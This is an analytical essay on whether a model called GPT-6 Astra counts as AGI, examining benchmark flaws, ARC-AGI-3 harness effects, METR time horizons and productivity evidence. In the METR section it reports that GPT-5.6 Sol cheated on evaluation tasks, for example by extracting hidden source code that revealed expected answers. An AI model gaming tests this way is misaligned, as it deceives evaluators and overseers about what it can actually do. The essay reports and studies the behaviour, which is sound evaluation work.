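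Astra clearly meets the first definition, because Chen and colleagues had already accepted weaker models. It probably fails the definition in OpenAI's charter, because much paid work is physical and Astra still fails many computer tasks, though we would need workers' scores on those tasks to know how much the failures matter. The Competent level is the hardest to judge. It allows some bad failures, so a system with very uneven abilities could reach it, but nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on a representative set of tasks. A single serious gap rules a system out under the last two definitions. Astra may well have such a gap in memory, but this is a guess because nobody has tested it.

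AGI Society's comparison supports leaving so much open. It finds no generally accepted test for AGI and notes that nobody has evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions. Even for Turing's imitation game, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, since a different model produced it.

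Researchers could fill some of these gaps fairly cheaply by giving the ten-ability tests to Astra and to a few hundred adults from the kind of sample that Burnell and colleagues recommend. The results would give Astra a score and show how many educated adults reach the 100 per cent that is supposed to represent them.

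## Do high scores carry over to unfamiliar problems?

A score for Astra on the ten-ability tests would be useful only to the extent that the tests have construct validity, meaning that they measure the abilities they are meant to measure. The JAMA questions lacked it as a test of reading medical images, because GPT-5 could answer most of them without the pictures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviews 445 conference articles on LLM benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

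A model may have seen the questions or answers in training, a problem researchers call contamination. The questions may be faulty, so that the marking rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. Developers may also have trained the model for the test, as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified shows the first two problems clearly. Each task is a bug report or feature request that a programmer has already resolved, taken from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets this description and the code from before the change, and has to write its own solution. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, most of which check that the solution works or that nothing else broke. OpenAI made the "Verified" version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500.

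The best score then rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The hidden tests often required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem could be solved with a function of any name, but the tests accepted only `get_annotation`. Another described a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

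The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble solving. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the whole test. If they were all impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already scored 80.9 per cent. The slowdown may therefore have been due more to the test than to the models.

But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini did so for one problem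 when given little more than the problem's ID.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI audited that test too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the code, and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the test. In a separate review, engineers checked the same 286, five to a problem, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken, though neither review looked closely at the 445 that the filter had passed.

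A model that scores 80.3 per cent has passed about 587 problems. By the lower count only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it, although OpenAI found contamination to be rarer in this test. Nobody can therefore tell from the 80.3 per cent how good LLMs are at programming, though none of this shows that they are bad at it.

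Training aimed at a test is harder to prove, because developers rarely publish what they trained on. A change to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of models, gives a hint. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that in October 2026 the index began to rely heavily on secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and that Chinese open models dropped by tens of per cent overnight. Their developers could have aimed at the old public tasks, but the drop could also have happened because the new tasks were harder and those models were weaker.

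### Tests built to be new

One remedy is to keep the problems secret and make each one different, as Chollet did with his ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, has since produced two more versions and describes all three in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, then a last "before" grid on its own. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after" grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. People need about 30 seconds per task on average. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in a task. For example, a shape's colour might depend on how many holes it has, according to a key in the corner of the grid. People need minutes for these. The score in both versions is the share of tasks solved.

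ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze and discover how its guards and moving patrols behave. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

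| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Models took about five years to score well on the first version of ARC-AGI. A preview of o3 then reached 75 per cent at about $200 per task, and 88 per cent at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post. On the second version, the best commercial model was still at 37.6 per cent in ARC Prize's review of 2025. On the third, models took less than six months to score well. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 per cent for that model in July, and Astra roughly doubled this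 in September, even by the lower of its two scores.

These results could show that models have become better at new problems, or that developers have trained them on similar ones. ARC Prize suspects the second explanation for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. A developer could also make the puzzles familiar by having a model invent millions of similar ones and solve them, checking the solutions by computer, and training on the successful reasoning.

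The colours are good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC data, which is unsurprising because much of it is public. They don't show that Google generated millions of puzzles, or how much either practice raised the score. But either one makes a high score weaker evidence of general competence.

### Counting the moves

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as on how far it gets. For each level,

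S = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. The scoring caps S slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels they carry weights of 1 to 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10 per cent.

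A model that succeeds fairly often but slowly can therefore still score close to zero. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) notes that the model loses no points for thinking between moves, however long it takes.

### What 100 per cent means for people

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Both can be true, because every game can be solvable by some people even if the average tester scores well below 100 per cent.

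ARC Prize tested each game on about ten members of the public and kept it if at least two finished every level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, in which players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's average also includes partial credit for levels completed in unfinished attempts, and deductions for slow attempts.

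The human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people try a game with one level. Six give up, and the others finish in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two, so the baseline is 40. The three fastest players score 100 per cent, the fourth scores (40/50)² = 64 per cent, and the six who gave up score zero, which makes the average over all ten 36.4 per cent. People have still solved the game, and a machine must finish it in 40 actions or fewer to get full marks.

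The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar gap. At least two people solved each task within two attempts, but typical people averaged 60 per cent, as *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* notes. That average is uncertain. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the technical paper gives 75 per cent, apparently because that figure includes many easier public tasks.

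The contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" compares whichever people happened to solve each game with one model that had to play them all. A forum commenter called momom2 describes the contrast as "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis to get the desired result. The complaint is fair, but "p-hacking" seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and later made the baseline easier by replacing the second-best player with the median one.

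If we compare against the average tester instead, the gap at launch was still very large, at 0.50 per cent against about 48. In September it reversed, as even Astra's lower score was 62.7 per cent. Astra also earned that score on private games, where the average person would probably do worse. The testers may not have shown their best, though. They attempted about nine games in 90 minutes for a fixed fee plus $5 for each one solved, and half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Some testers probably gave up on games they could have solved and moved on to another.

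### Two harnesses, two scores

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model playing the same 55 private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Under its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces long conversations with shorter summaries.

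OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves but not of its reasons for them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures, while one level of a public game takes about 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

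ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

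The case for accepting the 99.9 per cent score is that people remember what they were thinking two moves ago. The Standard harness makes a model work rather like someone who can't form new memories and relies on a notebook, and nobody tested the human players that way. The two features also contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them for every kind of work in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

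ARC Prize originally refused to count results from harnesses because a person can build the answer into one. It showed this with a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. These are good reasons to distrust a harness made for the test, but they don't apply to one that only preserves what the model has worked out. An average of 99.9 per cent is also too high for a harness that fails on some games, as Duke's did. A harness with memory doesn't produce high scores by itself, either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May score of 5.2 per cent on the public games for an adapted version of OpenClaw that had memory and could run code.

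The opposing argument is that the adapter hides a weakness. Without it, Astra could still write down anything it would need later, and ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise and compact. Yet Astra scored at least 36 points lower with those notes than with its reasoning preserved. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under these conditions. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves, so outsiders can't check what the model is relying on.

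I think the higher score better shows whether Astra can solve unfamiliar problems, because the adapter gives it something that every human player had. The lower score is better for comparing models. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol got that score on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The lower score also shows a real limitation, which would matter wherever a system has to hand its work over through notes.

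Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the stronger criticism that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. But ARC Prize ran the tests itself, and its description of the adapter mentions retained reasoning and compaction but no special prompts.

The effect may not be limited to OpenAI. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with Strands' general-purpose harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. Strands makes the harness and ran the test itself, so the claim needs checking on private games.

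Researchers also disagree about whether perception limits models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. People look at a picture, while the official set-up gives models the grid as text. The November paper *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines scores. ARC Prize's own paper had denied that perception was the limiting factor, because models could solve some games from the same text once they had a suitable strategy. That shows the text contains enough information, but not that models can use it as easily as people use a picture. If perception does determine scores, a low score is weaker evidence that a model can't reason about new situations.

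### Faster than people, in one respect

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize says it had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. This expectation was specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike the doubts Chen and colleagues complain about, which shift as AI improves.

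The comparison counts only moves in the game. It leaves out the thinking between moves and everything Astra learned in training, which Chollet's original measure of intelligence would count against it. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but we can't conclude that it is a more efficient learner overall.

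We also don't know whether AI learns the way people do. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud during 144 successful runs at the public games, and collected records of LLMs playing the same games. These data could show whether people and LLMs form and discard similar guesses about the rules.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model has effectively reached human parity on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. But ARC Prize writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and says it made clear when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike an office, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and each is small enough for Astra to summarise in a few lines of its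 own shorthand.

Even within such games, we can't yet tell how much of Astra's success is due to practice. It is unlikely to have memorised the private games, which were secret, but developers had more than five months to train on invented games in the same format, and only OpenAI has a full record of what Astra trained on. ARC Prize could test this by writing puzzles in a format that did not exist when Astra was trained and giving them to both Astra and first-time human players. If Astra still did as well as the people, its score would be very hard to explain by practice.

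## Does competence carry over to long jobs and new learning?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person minutes and has fixed rules, while a job can last for years, and people usually get better at it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus claim that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to formulate their tasks. Chen and colleagues accept, in a passage that a reader quotes at Daily Nous, that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy.

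Will Conner replies there that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in response to new situations. Long jobs require some of this even when somebody else sets the overall goal. A programmer asked to make a website faster must decide what to measure first and what to try next if the first idea fails. Tests of long tasks therefore provide some evidence about the autonomy Conner has in mind, though they can't show whether a system would start anything unprompted.

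### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. It uses more than a hundred tasks that a computer can mark, mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent.

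METR's long tasks resemble debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. The shape of the curve explains why. It is a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

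where t is the human time, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = H / 4^(1/β). If H is 16 hours and β is 1, the curve gives these values:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 20% | 64 hours |

I chose these numbers for simplicity, but they are close to METR's for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours. The gap is wide because a task's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 per cent figure is more useful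 if somebody can easily check the work and ask for another attempt, but it is a poor guide for work that has to be right the first time.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's human testers start each task with no background knowledge of the project, so METR compares the agent with a new hire or a freelancer, and the result doesn't show that the agent can replace a professional for two days. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some of the differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer scores everything, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

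METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving, computer use and other fields. The trends were similar, but the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work, so a single number can't measure how long a job AI can do.

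### Running out of hard tasks

METR can place a model on this scale only if the model fails some of the tasks, and by early 2026 the strongest models were failing too few. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. An enlarged suite contained 31 longer tasks, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. For the strongest models, the most important part of the curve therefore depended on estimates of how long people would take.

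In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
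| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of 40-hour weeks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

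Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. So the critics' claim that LLMs struggle with long tasks is out of date for software work that a computer can check.

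### Work without an answer key

The same update found the models much weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can automatically reinforce correct answers in mathematics and programming, but have no automatic check on whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

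Most people couldn't design a test that METR would want to use, either. The first result shows that models fall short of specialists, which is evidence that they don't meet definitions of AGI that compare AI with the people who do each job. It is much weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues, who compare AI with individual people.

METR has also tried a task with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from interviews that cutting the time by a further 1 per cent takes a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that don't work. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,500.

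METR gave six models the record from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. It calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. The gains are small, but many enthusiasts had worked on the record for almost two years, and most programmers could not beat it.

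In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that the agents could write and run the code and were weaker at deciding what would make a convincing answer.

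### Real tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the work their own staff give it. Naam calculates from these data that the systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He concludes that the famous benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work.

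Some of this gap comes from comparing AI with different people. METR times newcomers, while the companies' figures are for people who know their own code. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four to explain.

An 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with length. Suppose that 15 per cent of requests fail however short they are, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks. In the example with a 16-hour horizon, the curve becomes

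P(t) = 0.85 / (1 + t/16),

and the 80 per cent horizon falls from four hours to one. If 20 per cent of requests failed this way, no task would be short enough. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and thinks that the uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions. Even so, 16 minutes tells us more about how often AI fails at work than about the longest job it can do.

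His point about growth is harder to explain. OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on the benchmark trend. The expert's greater speed and a constant rate of failure would not cause that, because each would shorten the horizon by the same proportion every month and leave its growth rate unchanged. Staff may have begun to give AI harder tasks as it improved, or progress on tidy tasks may carry over less and less to untidy ones.

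People also still do part of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. An agent that asks for help at the right moment may be a good colleague, but the person who helps shares the credit for the success. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, so it still fails often even on tasks that researchers set out in advance.

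### More code, few more releases

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

A simple formula shows how both can be true. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

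1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, writing it 2.8 times as fast raises the rate of releases by only 27 per cent, because deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval take as long as before.

METR found a similar gap when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the company's best unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to the company's index of benchmark scores. The formula gives 1.9 if the twelvefold gain applies to about half the work.

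The 12 is probably too high in any case. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but is very unsure of that number. It also warns that the index may exaggerate progress because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion. The researchers mainly used AI as an assistant and kept control of the work.

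We can't tell from such figures why the rest of the work stays slow. Some of it may be too hard for AI, and some may consist of waiting for a long experiment or a lawyer's signature, which would delay even a very intelligent person.

### Intelligence and profit

The critics treat weak economic results as evidence against AGI. Marcus and his co-authors cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a 2025 report that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. The abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects?* also reports small effects. Average time savings were 2.8 per cent, and the study rules out effects above 1 per cent on hours in any occupation. All this evidence predates systems that can do a week's programming.

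Chen and colleagues answer that industry leaders set standards suited to making money, such as perfect reliability or instant learning, and that we don't require these of individual people. Johnson summarises their view as being that speed, efficiency and profit may result from general intelligence but don't define it. This seems right, because a retired judge is still intelligent even though she earns nothing from it, and the shipping container transformed world trade without being intelligent at all.

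Economic evidence still has some value despite this reply. If a system could do an office manager's whole job for a tenth of her salary, many firms would eventually notice, so several years without an economic effect would give us good reason to doubt that it could. But law, habit and cost can delay that effect for a long time. We can learn about a system's abilities sooner by watching it attempt the job, and we have fewer other explanations to rule out.

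### Learning from few examples

METR's tests and the workplace data mostly measure what a system can already do. People also learn new things quickly, from little data or practice, which researchers call sample efficiency. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Leading LLMs train on trillions of words, tens of thousands of times as many. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives driving as another example. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's robotaxis have logged millions of hours.

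The Comment answers with its example of a chess master who took ten years to reach the level that another reached in one. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that the difference between infants and LLMs is far too large for this comparison. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas an LLM learns only through the sheer amount of data. But LLMs have predicted freshly generated sequences they could not have seen in training, so they can pick up at least some patterns from examples. In the same discussion, David Duffy accepts that children need much less data but questions whether this makes the two kinds of learning incommensurable. Joshua Harris considers the difference in data strong evidence that they are.

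*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from late 2025, raises a better objection to the chess master example. It discusses AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after copying human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so the post concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did.

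More importantly, StarCraft players keep changing their tactics. AlphaStar could beat a professional over five games, but the post argues that a professional would win a series of a hundred games spread over a month, because only the professional would study his opponent's habits. Chess masters also prepare new openings against one another. The master who took ten years is equally good on the day of the test, but he will fall behind if he also takes ten times as long to absorb a new opening.

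AlphaStar is a poor model of an LLM, though, because it learned one game and started without any general knowledge. On its first attempts at the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline. A system can evidently learn very inefficiently in training and quite efficiently afterwards, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. The post also says that no LLM has ever produced a correct new idea in any field, but the mathematical results have since made that claim out of date.

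Chen and colleagues also treat evolution as a kind of prior training. A child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so it may be unfair to count only the words she has heard. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly counts learning from earlier in life, noting that a teenager who needs 30 hours to learn to drive has already spent years seeing, moving and judging distances.

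Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. A comment under *On zero knowledge intelligence* points out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte. A trillion 16-bit weights take up about two thousand gigabytes. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* therefore compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a network, and the training to a person's lifetime of learning. By that analogy, evolution corresponds to the engineers' work, so the child's tens of millions of words should be compared with the LLM's trillions after all.

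I think this comparison is the better one, but the appeal to evolution would not help the Comment's argument much even if it were right. It would explain why people can learn from so little, but it would not show that LLMs can do the same. If general intelligence includes coping with new work, we should compare how quickly people and LLMs learn that work now, wherever the ability came from.

### Learning on the job

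A user can explain an invented card game to an LLM and play it with the model, but a week later the model will have no information about the game unless the harness has saved notes. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another forum post from November 2025, lists six problems on which it says LLMs have made no progress at all, including continual learning, generalisation and reliability. The results of 2026 make this claim hard to defend for generalisation and reliability. It is easier to defend for continual learning, because a model that reads its notes is using a record of its experience but has not been changed by that experience.

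That may not matter if the notes are good enough. A lawyer who looks up a case does as well as one who remembers it. But notes preserve only what the writer chose to write down. Even on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its visible notes than when the harness also preserved its private reasoning. If so much is lost within one small game, a year's experience in an office will be even harder to pass on in writing.

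METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. A model that matches a newcomer at the start could therefore be far behind her a year later, unless the notes it keeps let it improve at a similar rate.

For now, companies mostly deal with this by replacing the model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Each new model can be better at programming than the last, and may contain more information about the world. But it still has to get details about the office manager's workplace, such as which colleagues have fallen out, from someone's notes.

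## What companies and forecasters mean by AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks it matters whether an AI system can learn from its users and adapt to what they need. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he calls it a detail whether the system keeps its memories in its weights or in notes, and says that "we're into the AGI era now". Other people with money in AI made similar announcements in 2026, but they didn't all mean the same thing by AGI.

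### A company worth a billion dollars

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. He said twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived, first in March on the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposed a "ridiculous definition perhaps" of AGI as an AI that could "essentially do your job" by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

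Huang then made the test much easier. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he said. He thought an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and that the business might close soon afterwards. Three billion customers would bring in $1.5 billion. But Fridman had also asked for an AI that could find customers, sell to them and manage a team, and Huang's example requires little of that. Huang didn't name any company that an AI had built. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Building Nvidia has been his job for over 30 years, so by his own account AI fails the test as Fridman first put it.

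According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, few AI researchers accept the test, because most definitions of AGI cover a vast range of cognitive skills and a successful business may not need them all. The test is also too hard, because hardly anyone has built a billion-dollar company and nearly every intelligent person would fail it.

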